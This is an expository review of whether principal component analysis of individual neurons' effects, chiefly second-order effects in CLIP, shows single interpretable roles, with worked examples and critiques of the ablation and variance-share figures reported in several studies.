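# Whether low-rank summaries of neuron behaviour reveal single interpretable roles

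## What does it mean to summarise a neuron's effect with one direction?

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, called neurons, whose settings are learned from data. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work inside, and they often want to describe what a single neuron does. A neuron can change the network's output in different ways on different inputs, so a full description would be a very long list. A low-rank summary is shorter. To make one, a researcher records the neuron's effect for each of many inputs as a vector (a list of numbers), then looks for one direction, or a few, along which most of the effects lie, usually with principal component analysis (PCA). If the first direction accounts for most of the variation, this suggests, but does not prove, that the neuron does one thing.

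One direction can summarise a neuron's effect even when the neuron has no single interpretable role. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They found that a single direction approximates one kind of effect of each neuron, and that these directions often combine unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars.

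### What a neuron adds to the network

CLIP's image model and most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and keeps a vector for each token. Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate, each updating these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear map and "writes" to it by adding its result.

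The neurons discussed here are in the MLP layers. Each neuron uses its input weights to take a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, then passes the sum through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation *p*. The neuron then adds *p* × *w* to the stream, where *w* is its vector of output weights, which is the same for every input.

When a neuron writes to the residual stream, its activation sets how strongly it writes along a fixed direction, and in some designs the activation can also reverse that direction. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the "gated" neurons of language models such as Llama and Gemma, whose activation is a product of two readings of the stream. That product can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its output weights in one context and subtract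 them in another.

Differences in direction arise in later layers, largely the attention layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from some tokens to others. A head's attention weights determine how much it takes from each token, and they depend on the input. Its value-output matrix, which is fixed after training, determines what it extracts from a token's vector and what it writes as a result. When a head reads a neuron's contribution, this matrix turns *w* into a new vector, which differs from head to head. Since the attention weights vary between images, so does the mixture of these new vectors. The neuron's combined effect through all the later heads can therefore point one way for a photograph of a dog and another way for a street scene.

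### CLIP and its joint image-text space

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which produce vectors with the same number of dimensions. Training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of an image and its caption, and lowers the similarity of mismatched pairs. This places images and captions in a joint image-text space. CLIP can then classify a picture without further training by encoding phrases such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picking the phrase whose vector is closest to the picture's.

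In the transformer version of the image encoder, the tokens are image patches plus one extra "class token". A linear projection maps the class token's final vector into the joint space, giving the image's representation. Because the residual stream is a sum, this representation is also a sum, with one term from each layer or head (a normalisation step complicates the algebra slightly). Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used this to describe attention heads in words. Each head's contribution is a vector in the joint space, so they could compare it with encoded captions. The best-fitting captions for one head were about a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle and an oval, which suggests that the head deals with shapes. The same comparison works for a direction that PCA finds in a neuron's effects, so CLIP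 is a convenient model for studying whether one direction corresponds to one concept.

### Direct, second-order and indirect effects

A neuron's "effect on the output" can refer to three quantities. The direct effect is what the neuron adds to the output through the residual stream, without passing through any later layer. The second-order effect is what it adds through the value-output matrices of later attention heads. The indirect effect is the full change in the output when a researcher replaces the neuron's activation, usually with its average over many inputs, and runs the rest of the network.

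```
direct         neuron --> residual stream --> output

second-order   neuron --> residual stream --> value-output
                          matrices of later heads --> output

indirect       neuron --> residual stream --> everything later,
                          free to react --> output
```

The second-order effect treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out any influence the neuron has on them. It also leaves out any influence on later neurons. The indirect effect includes both influences, along with "self-repair", in which other parts of the network make up for the missing neuron and so hide its normal contribution. A direction that summarises one of the three effects well may not summarise the others well.

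### Principal component analysis on one neuron

PCA starts from a table. Here, each row is one input, such as an image, and each column is one coordinate of a single neuron's effect on that input. With 5,000 images and effects of 500 coordinates each, the table has 5,000 rows and 500 columns. *Principal component analysis* (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016) gives the standard calculation, which for a table with *n* rows is as follows.

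1. Subtract from each column its mean. Call the result *X*.
2. Form the covariance matrix *S* = *X*ᵀ*X* / (*n* − 1). Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and its other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of *S*, that is, the vectors *a* of length one for which *Sa* = λ*a* for some number λ. That number, the eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along *a*. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, is the first principal component.
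4. Divide λ₁ by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This is the variance share of the first component.

If every effect is a multiple of one fixed direction, the set of effects is rank-one and the share is 100 per cent. Otherwise, replacing each row by the mean plus a suitable multiple of the first component gives a smaller total squared error than using any other single direction. The sign of a component is arbitrary, since *a* and −*a* satisfy the same equation. Effects can point either way along a component, so a neuron that promotes something on half its inputs and suppresses it on the other half can still have a share of 100 per cent.

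No particular share of the variation counts as high enough. Jolliffe and Cadima mention 70 per cent as a common cut-off for deciding how many components to keep, and call it subjective. One of their examples shows how much the first component can leave out even when its share is large. In nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, the first component captured 78.8 per cent of the variation and amounted to overall size. The second captured only 16.7 per cent and reflected shape, but the teeth fell into two groups along this component, which probably came from two different animals.

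Suppose a neuron's effect has two coordinates, and a researcher measures it on four images. The mean effect is (3, −3).

| Image | Effect | Effect minus the mean | Position along the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, −1) | (2, 2) | 2.83 |
| B | (1, −5) | (−2, −2) | −2.83 |
| C | (4, −4) | (1, −1) | 0 |
| D | (2, −2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

After the mean is subtracted, the squares in each column sum to 10 and the products of the two columns sum to 6. Dividing by *n* − 1 = 3 gives a covariance matrix with 10/3 on the diagonal and 6/3 off it. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 16/3 and 4/3. The first component is therefore the direction (1, 1), which accounts for 16/20, or 80 per cent, of the variance.

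That figure doesn't show how unevenly the one-direction summary fits the images. It reproduces images A and B exactly, but for C and D it returns the mean, (3, −3), and loses everything that distinguished them. The share is calculated from squared deviations, so the inputs with the largest deviations dominate it. A share of 80 per cent would also be a far stronger result with 500 coordinates, where the first share could in principle be as low as 0.2 per cent, than with two, where it can never fall below 50 per cent.

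If we repeat the calculation on the raw effects, without subtracting the mean, the total squared length of the four effects is 92, of which 76 lies along (1, −1) and 16 along (1, 1). The leading direction is now (1, −1), with a share of 83 per cent. The centred calculation, which describes how the neuron's push changes from image to image, gave a similar share for a direction at right angles to this one. Of the 76 units along (1, −1), 72 come from the mean, so the uncentred direction mostly describes the neuron's average push.

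Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, prove that the centred and uncentred calculations give the same first direction when the first centred component is parallel to the mean. In general, the directions can differ, and leaving the mean in can by itself produce a dominant direction. A method's name does not always identify the calculation a study used. Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a matrix technique that can carry out either one, but Jolliffe and Cadima regret that some fields use the name only for the uncentred version.

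This analysis applies PCA to each neuron separately, so a layer of 3,000 neurons yields 3,000 tables, each with its own first component and its own share of variation captured by that component. A more familiar kind of PCA uses a single table with one column for each neuron's activations, and its components are patterns of joint activity. Wu and Pillow (2025), in *Reduced-rank regression for neural communication*, note that a few such components capture much of the variability in many recordings from large populations of brain cells. That finding describes how neurons vary together, and each neuron could still have a scattered effect on whatever comes next.

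### What "one role" can mean

A neuron can have one role in three senses: one kind of thing makes it fire (its input role), it pushes the output in one direction when it fires (its output role), or it serves one purpose in the network's behaviour as a whole.

Most of the vocabulary was developed to describe input roles. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call a neuron monosemantic if it corresponds to a single concept and polysemantic if it corresponds to several unrelated ones, giving the example of a neuron that both cats and cars activate. One explanation they discuss for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. A neuron can also be called polysemantic for its output role, if it writes towards several concepts that people regard as unrelated.

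A neuron's input role and output role can differ. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature (their term covers single neurons as well as other directions inside a model) that activates mainly on sentences about business and finance, and promotes the concept of war when it is active. The two roles make sense together, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but neither could be guessed from the other. When they compared automatically written descriptions, those based on activating inputs were better at predicting what would trigger a feature, while those based on outputs were better at helping a judge recognise text that the model had produced with the feature turned up. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 per cent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*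 (2024) reports a feature with a simple output role, making a model produce words to do with reputation, but with no simple description of its triggers.

In other neurons, the two roles are close. Gerstner and Schütze compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 language models and found that a large proportion write roughly the direction they detect, or its opposite. Others write a direction unrelated to anything they detect. A neuron could also fall between these cases, for example by detecting "Ireland" and writing "Dublin".

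The third sense, purpose, depends on the rest of the network. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) distinguishes what a neuron represents from which later components can read its output. Two neurons with the same output direction may contribute to different computations if they are in different layers, because different components follow them. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) points out that a neuron's contribution is added to everything the residual stream already holds, which also makes it hard to trace behaviour back to one neuron.

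The first principal component describes a neuron's output role, for whichever of the three effects went into the table. It contains no information about the input role, because shuffling which image goes with which effect would leave the covariance matrix, and therefore the component, unchanged. To learn what triggers the neuron, one has to check which inputs score high or low along the component. The output role may also involve more than one concept, since one direction can lie close to several words at once. For example, Gandelsman and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that writes towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

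A high variance share does not show that a neuron serves a purpose, because the share is a ratio and ignores the size of the effects. If all of a neuron's effects were a thousand times smaller, the share would be the same. Each neuron in CLIP has fixed output weights, so its direct effect is rank-one, apart from the complication of normalisation. Yet when Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) replaced the direct effects of all the MLP layers with their averages in three versions of CLIP, accuracy at classifying images fell by only about one to three percentage points.

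## How was the single-direction result for CLIP neurons obtained?

In a paper at ICLR 2025, Gandelsman and colleagues set out to label thousands of CLIP neurons with words automatically. They needed an effect of each neuron that was large enough to matter and simple enough to describe with one direction in the joint image-text space. They chose the second-order effect after rejecting the other two they considered, and their single-direction result holds only for that effect.

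### Why the direct and indirect effects would not do

CLIP's image representation comes from the class token alone, so a neuron's direct effect is only what it adds to that token. Anything it adds to an image patch can affect the output only if a later attention head moves it to the class token.

The direct effect also hardly varies between images. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct effect of every MLP layer with its average across images, a procedure called mean-ablation, and CLIP lost little accuracy. This implies that the neurons directly add much the same thing to the class token whatever the image. Gandelsman and colleagues used the same method to trace most of the direct effect on the output to the last four attention layers. A neuron that helps CLIP tell a dog from a street is therefore likely to do so through attention.

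A neuron's indirect effect includes every path from the neuron to the output, but Gandelsman and colleagues expected it to reveal little. Many CLIP neurons encode the same concept, so when one is removed, the others still supply it. They also cited self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for the removed neuron.

They cited work on language models for self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named person plays. They knocked out one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from a different prompt. When they knocked out an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more support for the model's preferred answer, and late MLP layers that normally reduce that support reduced it less. When the knocked-out layer was in the middle of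 the network, these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost support.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured self-repair as the gap between what a head contributes directly and what the model loses without it. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word, and removing the head lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between words and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head. Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation, a step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges what is left.

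A neuron's measured indirect effect can be hard to summarise with one direction because it combines the neuron's own contribution with all the changes that removing the neuron causes in later layers. If those changes differ from image to image, the effects scatter, and the first principal component explains less of their variance, even when the neuron's own contribution always points the same way.

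It is less clear than the CLIP study suggests whether self-repair hides a neuron's function or forms part of it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the "repair" is already present before any ablation. They studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the verdict. They then turned down the signal in those neurons in steps, from its normal value to its value on the opposite kind of statement. The contributions of later components changed in a straight line as the signal changed, whereas a backup that switches on when the signal disappears would have stayed flat and then jumped. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at two further strengths with a typical error of 9 per cent of the range.

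Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, 52 by opposing the neuron and 16 by reinforcing it. On this account, a component that seems to compensate when a neuron is removed was already opposing that neuron, and now has less to oppose. They also attribute at most 4.5 per cent to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda do, though for neurons rather than heads. The 81 components were chosen for their connection with words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, and CLIP may behave differently. But if components in CLIP do oppose its neurons in this way, the second-order effect measures a neuron's influence before that opposition, and the indirect effect measures what remains after it. The indirect effect, even if it looks untidy, would then be the better guide to what the neuron changes in the working model.

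### Deriving the second-order effect

The second-order effect covers paths that run from a neuron through a single later attention head to the output. For one neuron in layer *l* and an image *I*, the formula has four steps.

1. At token *i*, the neuron has activation *p*ᵢ(*I*) and adds *p*ᵢ(*I*) × *w* to the residual stream, where *w* is its fixed vector of output weights.
2. In a later attention layer *l′*, each head *h* gives token *i* an attention weight *a*ᵢ(*I*) and multiplies the token's vector *z*ᵢ by its value-output matrix *W*. The layer adds to the class token the sum of *a*ᵢ(*I*) × *W* × *z*ᵢ over all heads and all tokens.
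3. The vector *z*ᵢ is itself a sum, and *p*ᵢ(*I*) × *w* is one of its terms. With the attention weights held fixed, the whole expression is linear, so the neuron's part can be separated from the rest by putting *p*ᵢ(*I*) × *w* in place of *z*ᵢ.
4. Multiplying by the projection matrix *P* takes the result into the joint image-text space. Adding up over all later attention layers gives the neuron's second-order effect, φ(*I*).

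```
φ(I) =  sum over later layers l', heads h and tokens i of

        [ p_i(I) × a_i(I) ]   ×   [ P × W × w ]
          a number that            a vector that is the
          depends on the image     same for every image

        (a_i and W differ for each layer l' and head h)
```

Each later head thus has one fixed vector for this neuron, and the image determines only how much each vector contributes to the neuron's effect. Suppose two heads follow the neuron, with fixed vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂, and the neuron fires on a single patch with activation 2. If the heads give that patch attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1, the effect is 1.0 *v*₁ + 0.2 *v*₂. On another image, with the same activation but weights of 0.1 and 0.6, the effect is 0.2 *v*₁ + 1.2 *v*₂. The neuron's output is the same for both images, but the two effects point in different directions unless *v*₁ and *v*₂ are parallel.

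The formula does not force the effects onto one line, although the number of later heads limits how many dimensions the effects can span.

Besides the responses of later neurons, the formula omits a neuron's influence on the attention weights, which a head computes from two further readings of the tokens, called queries and keys. It also omits paths that run through one attention head and then another. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge leaving out queries and keys, and interactions between neurons. For example, they say that a neuron that writes towards "dog" may not fire when another is writing towards "frog".

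CLIP normalises the tokens before each attention layer and often again before the final projection, so the experiments used a longer version of the formula that includes both steps. Normalisation scales the vectors by an amount that depends on the image. The other added terms are mostly constants, which drop out when the mean is subtracted. The longer formula still takes the size of the residual stream as given, so it does not capture the kind of self-repair that Rushing and Nanda traced to normalisation.

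### The experiments

The main experiments used OpenAI's ViT-B-32, a version of CLIP with 12 layers and about 3,000 neurons in each MLP layer. Gandelsman and colleagues computed every neuron's second-order effect on about 5,000 training images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They then altered those effects and measured how well the model classified other ImageNet images.

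They first mean-ablated a whole layer at a time, replacing each neuron's second-order effect in the final image representation with that neuron's average effect. Layers 8, 9 and 10 mattered most. This is expected, because a neuron's second-order effect is defined as its share of what later attention layers add to the output, and these layers come just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects, 9 to 11. The last MLP layer has no second-order effect because no attention layer follows it. Neurons in the early layers could still matter despite their small second-order effects, because they may work through longer paths that the formula omits.

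The team then repeated the ablation on subsets of images to test how often a neuron matters. Accuracy barely changed when they averaged away a neuron's effect on all images except those where it was largest, but it dropped significantly when they did so only on the 100 images where the effect was largest. They concluded that each neuron has a significant effect on fewer than 2 per cent of images. That figure seems to depend on the cutoff they chose, and they don't report a natural gap between large and small effects. Still, the result means that a neuron's role has to be judged on a small minority of images.

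The test of the single direction concentrated on that minority when fitting the direction:

1. For each neuron, select the images on which its second-order effect is largest.
2. Apply PCA to those effects and keep the first principal component, *r*.
3. Average the neuron's effect over all 5,000 or so images to get a constant vector, *b*.
4. Replace the effect on each test image with *x*(*I*) × *r* + *b*, where the coefficient *x*(*I*) is the only part that depends on the image.

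They did this for every neuron in a layer at once, and accuracy fell by a negligible amount, whichever layer they chose.

Finally, they compared second-order and indirect effects in layer 9. With nothing removed, this model labels roughly 60 per cent of ImageNet images correctly.

| Layer 9 of ViT-B-32 | Second-order effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after mean-ablating the layer | 29.6% | 52.3% |
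| Variance share of the first component | 48.2% | 11.0% |

The accuracy figures are the study's best evidence of self-repair in CLIP. Replacing the neurons' activations blocks every route by which they affect the output, while ablating their second-order effects blocks only one kind. Without compensation, one would expect replacing the activations to do more harm, but it left accuracy at 52.3 per cent, compared with 29.6 per cent after the second-order ablation. This is because the later layers ran again after the activations were replaced and could react, whereas the second-order ablation edits a finished representation. The estimate of how CLIP would perform without these neurons' variation is therefore 52.3 per cent, not 29.6.

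The variance shares are harder to interpret. Gandelsman and colleagues say the second-order effect shows one-dimensional behaviour that the indirect effect lacks, and they count its higher share as an advantage. But the indirect effect also includes everything the formula leaves out, including changes in attention and the responses of later neurons. Any of these could scatter the indirect effect's directions, and the comparison can't separate them from self-repair. A share of 11.0 per cent means that the full consequences of changing one of these neurons are far from one-dimensional, and the single-direction result describes one component of them.

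The findings also held in ViT-L-14, a larger CLIP model trained on different images, except that the greatest loss from ablating one layer was smaller and the losses were spread over more layers. Using the one-direction version again caused negligible loss. Ablations of layers 8 to 10 in the smaller model also followed the same trends on ImageNet-R, a test set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet categories.

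### What the 48.2 per cent refers to

Gandelsman and colleagues don't state which images the 48.2 per cent covers, or whether they subtracted the mean first. In the instructions published with their code, they describe the component only as one that "approximates most of the behavior of a single neuron".

The reconstruction formula adds a constant *b*, which fits the standard, centred calculation. However, the paper defines *x*(*I*) as the length of the projection of the whole effect onto *r*, without subtracting the mean. Read literally, this counts part of the mean twice. If a neuron's effect along *r* is 5 on average and 7 on a certain image, a centred reconstruction gives 5 + 2 = 7, while the literal one gives 5 + 7 = 12. A length also can't be negative, so the literal version couldn't represent a neuron whose effect along *r* is positive for some images and negative for others. The code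 may well use a signed, centred coefficient. A follow-up study, *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025), uses the same formula and doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

Centring the effects first could greatly change the share that one direction accounts for, especially on the images where a neuron has its largest effects, which may all point in much the same direction. Suppose the effect along that direction is 9 on half of these images and 11 on the other half, with an unrelated scatter of plus or minus 1 at right angles. The main direction then accounts for 99 per cent of the total squared length without centring, but only half the variation after centring.

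The share of squared length along *r* also depends on which images are included. For example, a neuron might have a mean effect of zero, with effects of length 10 on 100 images and length 1 on the other 4,900. If *r* accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length of the large effects but almost none of the small ones, which point in all directions, its share over all 5,000 images is about 54 per cent. If the published figure covers the full set, it could understate how one-dimensional the neurons' large effects are. If it covers only the largest effects, the share over all images is probably lower than 48.2 per cent.

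The 48 per cent figure is also a single number for a layer of about 3,000 neurons. It could arise if every neuron had a share near 48 per cent, or if some neurons were at 90 per cent and others at 10.

### Why accuracy survives the loss of half the variation

If the 48.2 per cent figure applies to the effects that the reconstruction replaces, the one-direction version discards 51.8 per cent of their variation, measured in squared length. In ordinary length, the discarded part is √(51.8/48.2), or about 1.04, times the size of the part it keeps. For a typical effect, the reconstructed departure from the mean would point about 46 degrees away from the true one. Accuracy hardly changed despite this poor approximation.

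One reason is that the test adds up the effects of all the neurons in a layer before it measures the error. Gandelsman and colleagues counted the neurons with unusually large effects on a few example images and found between 29 and 59 per image in layer 9. Suppose that 36 neurons are active, and that each one's effect has a kept part of length 1 and a discarded part of length 1.04. If the kept parts all point the same way, their sum has length 36. If the discarded parts are independent of one another, they partly cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number, reaching 1.04 × √36, or about 6.2. The relative error for the layer is then 6.2/36, or about 0.17, even though it is 1.04 for each neuron.

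The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Kept parts of the 36 effects | Discarded parts | Relative error of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| All point the same way | Independent | 0.17 |
| All point the same way | Slightly alike (correlation of 0.1) | 0.37 |
| All point the same way | Identical | 1.04 |
| All at right angles to one another | Independent | 1.04 |

The top row is probably too favourable. The discarded parts come from the same later heads reacting to the same image, so they are probably correlated. The kept parts don't seem to agree perfectly either. When Gandelsman and colleagues described the active neurons in words, the word that best summed up an image came from only one or two of them. Neurons can push towards the same class without sharing their top word, but this isn't what one would expect from 36 identical pushes. The calculation shows that cancellation could explain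 the gap, but not how much of the gap it actually explains.

Accuracy can also miss errors, because CLIP's prediction changes only when an error leaves another class with a higher similarity score than the original winner. Suppose an image scores 0.30 for "Chihuahua" and 0.27 for the runner-up. The prediction stays the same if an error lowers both scores by 0.05, or if it shrinks the gap from 0.03 to 0.01.

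A large error in the vector can have little or no effect on the gap between two classes, because only the part of the error along the difference between the two class vectors changes that gap. This difference is a single direction in a space of 512 dimensions. If a discarded part of length 1.04 were spread evenly over the 511 dimensions outside the direction that was kept, it would typically measure about 0.05 along any one of them. Real discarded parts are mixtures of a limited number of vectors, one for each later head, so they occupy fewer dimensions and more of each could fall along the difference between the class vectors.

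The rest of the network also contributes to the accuracy measured after reconstruction, because the reconstruction changes only one layer's second-order effects and leaves the later heads' other inputs in place. With layer 9's second-order effects fixed at their averages, the model still classifies 29.6 per cent of images correctly, against 0.1 per cent for random guessing among 1,000 classes. The relevant range for the reconstruction test is therefore the roughly 30 points between 29.6 per cent and the intact model's accuracy.

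One coefficient per neuron and image recovers nearly all the accuracy that mean-ablation removes, so the chosen directions must carry most of what layer 9's second-order effects contribute to classification. This kind of reconstruction doesn't always work so well. When Bu and Gandelsman rebuilt neurons' contributions from one direction in a CLIP model with a different architecture, accuracy fell by about four percentage points.

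The same result is much weaker evidence about any particular neuron. For example, 150 of the roughly 3,000 neurons in the layer (5 per cent) could push in several quite different directions, and the one-direction version could lose everything they do. If they fired as often as the others, an image with 36 active neurons would include about two of them on average. The layer would then keep about 94 per cent of its active neurons' contributions. Since removing the variation in all of the layer's second-order effects lowers the score by only about 30 points, the loss from those two neurons could easily be too small to notice. To check one neuron, a researcher would have to replace only that neuron's effect, on images where the effect is large, and compare the rebuilt vectors with the originals.

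## How much does the first component capture in other models and other parts of a network?

In layer 9 of a transformer-based CLIP, the first component accounts for 48.2 per cent of the variation in neurons' second-order effects. No other study appears to have measured this share for single neurons in a different model. The closest studies either measure how well a model classifies images when each neuron's contribution is reduced to a few directions, or give the share of variance in something larger than a neuron, such as an attention head, a layer or a population of neurons. Published shares range from 1 per cent to over 93 per cent, and much of that range arises because they are shares of different quantities.

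### Neurons in CLIP-ResNet

Some versions of CLIP use a ResNet as the image encoder. A ResNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each of its neurons (or channels) has one activation per position. A nonlinearity follows every addition to the residual stream, so the output isn't simply the sum of the layers' contributions. Bu and Gandelsman therefore studied only the neurons of the last block, which feed directly into a final attention-pooling layer. The heads of that layer combine the positions into a single vector in the joint image-text space.

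As in the transformer version, a neuron's total contribution is a mixture of fixed vectors, one for each head. The smaller of the two models tested, RN50x16, has 48 heads. If a neuron's contributions varied equally in 48 dimensions, the first component would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation.

Bu and Gandelsman measured every neuron's contribution on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed each neuron's principal components from the 50 images where its contribution was largest. They then rebuilt the contributions of all neurons at once, using each neuron's mean and first few components, and measured accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

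| What they kept | Accuracy, RN50x16 | Accuracy, RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the full model) | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One component per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Two components per neuron | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Three components per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Four components per neuron | 70.0% | not reported |
| One component per neuron-head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |

Each neuron-head pair has only one fixed vector, so using one direction per pair loses nothing. For whole neurons, Bu and Gandelsman write that the first component explains much less of the variance, but they support this with the four-point fall in accuracy rather than a share of variance. They conclude that neurons in CLIP-ResNet, unlike those in CLIP's transformer version, are not rank-one.

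That contrast may be too sharp, because the two tests replaced very different amounts of the model. In CLIP-ResNet, the neurons' contributions add up to the entire image representation. Fixing them all at their averages would give every image the same representation and reduce accuracy to 0.1 per cent. The first components therefore had to recover all 70.6 points above chance, and they fell short by 3.8 points, or about 5 per cent. In the transformer, fixing layer 9's second-order effects at their averages lowers accuracy by only about 30 points. Losing 5 per cent of those would mean a drop of roughly 1.6 points, not far from the "negligible" drop that Gandelsman and colleagues describe. The two kinds of neuron could therefore be about equally close to one-dimensional.

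Accuracy is also an insensitive measure in CLIP-ResNet. When Bu and Gandelsman kept only the top 20 per cent of neuron-head pairs, ranked by the size of their largest contributions, and fixed the rest at their averages, accuracy fell by about five points. Reducing every neuron to one direction therefore lowered accuracy nearly as much as removing the variation of four-fifths of the pairs.

In RN50x16, the second component recovered 2.1 of the 3.8 lost points, the third 0.7 and the fourth 0.3. In RN50x64, the second recovered 1.8 of the 2.9 lost points and the third 0.5. Much of what the first component misses therefore lies along the second, at least for the layer as a whole. These figures could reflect strongly two-dimensional contributions in a minority of neurons or a slight second dimension in all of them. Some of the loss may also come from small contributions, since the components were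 fitted to each neuron's 50 largest.

### Attention heads

In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) measured the first component's share of the variance in attention heads. They ran 80,000 ImageNet images through five large vision transformers: OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), BLIP (another image-text model), ViT (an image classifier) and DINOv2 (which learned from images without labels). They recorded each head's direct effect on the output and applied PCA to each head separately. On average, the first component captured about 50 per cent of the variance in the earliest layers and about 10 per cent in the last ones.

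A head in these models writes within about 64 dimensions, so if its output varied equally in all of them, the first component would capture 1.6 per cent of the variation. Ten per cent is well above that, but it still leaves most of the variation to other components. It is also weak evidence about neurons, because a head passes on the output of many earlier neurons, and each neuron's contribution can lie along its own fixed direction while the head's total output varies in dozens of dimensions.

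The first component can also capture a low share of the variance because the data follow a curve. Points around a circle can each be described by one number, the angle, but PCA gives two components with 50 per cent of the variance each. Basile and colleagues looked for curvature by comparing the number of principal components needed to reach 99 per cent of the variance with an estimate of dimension from TwoNN. This method uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, so it can follow a curved surface.

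The two estimates were close in the early layers. Further into the network, the PCA count kept rising, while the TwoNN estimate peaked around the middle and then fell. Basile and colleagues take the widening gap as evidence that the outputs of late heads lie on curved surfaces. The fall in the first component's share from 50 to 10 per cent therefore overstates the increase in the number of independent ways the outputs can vary.

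Basile and colleagues also tested whether the first component alone is enough to label a head. For each head in the last four layers of OpenCLIP, they picked five captions with TextSpan, an existing method that finds captions to account for a head's whole output. They then picked five from the same pool using only the first component, and measured how many standard deviations the similarity between the two lists was from the average similarity between TextSpan's choices and the whole pool.

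One head, which TextSpan labels with captions about letters of the alphabet, scored almost five, and its two lists were nearly the same. Another head's lists shared only a general theme. The first component thus recovers the labels of some heads, while the roles of others seem to be spread over several components. Since the score ignores sign, two unusually dissimilar lists would also score highly, so the captions are better evidence than the score.

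At this depth, the first component captures only about 10 per cent on average, so a modest share may be enough to recover a head's label. But the heads with the best agreement could have larger shares than average.

The first component captures a larger share of the variation in some language models' attention heads. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) reports PCA on individual heads in models including Llama-3, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3. On one of its two datasets, the first three components accounted for 80 to 91 per cent of the variation in a head's output. Subtracting the published shares of the second and third leaves 44 to 53 per cent for the first. These were a few "decision heads" that the researchers had already selected, not a random sample. The researchers also pooled activations from runs with and without an attempt to persuade the model. If persuasion shifts a head's output in a consistent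 direction, pooling adds variance along that direction.

### Whole MLP layers

Basile and colleagues applied the same analysis to the total direct effect of each MLP layer. Each of the five models has 24 layers, numbered here from 0 to 23.

| Model | Highest first share | Lowest first share | Components for 99% of variance, last layer | TwoNN dimension, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 85% (layer 2) | 4% (layer 19) | 474 | 18 |
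| CLIP | 80% (layer 0) | 4% (layers 19–21) | 533 | 20 |
| DINOv2 | 85% (layer 1) | 2% (layer 22) | 917 | 15 |
| ViT | 25% (layers 1 and 3) | 1% (layers 12–22) | 922 | 19 |
| BLIP | 80% (layer 19) | 9% (layer 23) | 184 | 16 |

In four of the models, the first component's share is highest near the input and falls to a few per cent in later layers. In BLIP, however, it peaks at layer 19, so depth alone doesn't predict how much the first component captures.

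A dominant first component can still leave a lot of variety. In BLIP's layer 19, the first component holds 80 per cent of the variance, yet TwoNN estimates about 19 dimensions. The two figures are compatible because the variance share mostly reflects large differences between points, whereas TwoNN depends on small differences between neighbouring points.

These figures for whole layers can't be used to judge individual neurons. In ViT's later layers, the first component holds just 1 per cent of the variance, although each neuron's direct effect is essentially rank-one. The layer's output is high-dimensional because it sums the effects of thousands of neurons, which act along different fixed directions. A high figure for a layer is also uninformative about its individual neurons, because a few very active ones could account for most of the variance.

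### Populations of neurons

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied PCA to whole populations of neurons in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They compared each channel's activation with its contribution, meaning its effect on the score of the class the network ranked first.

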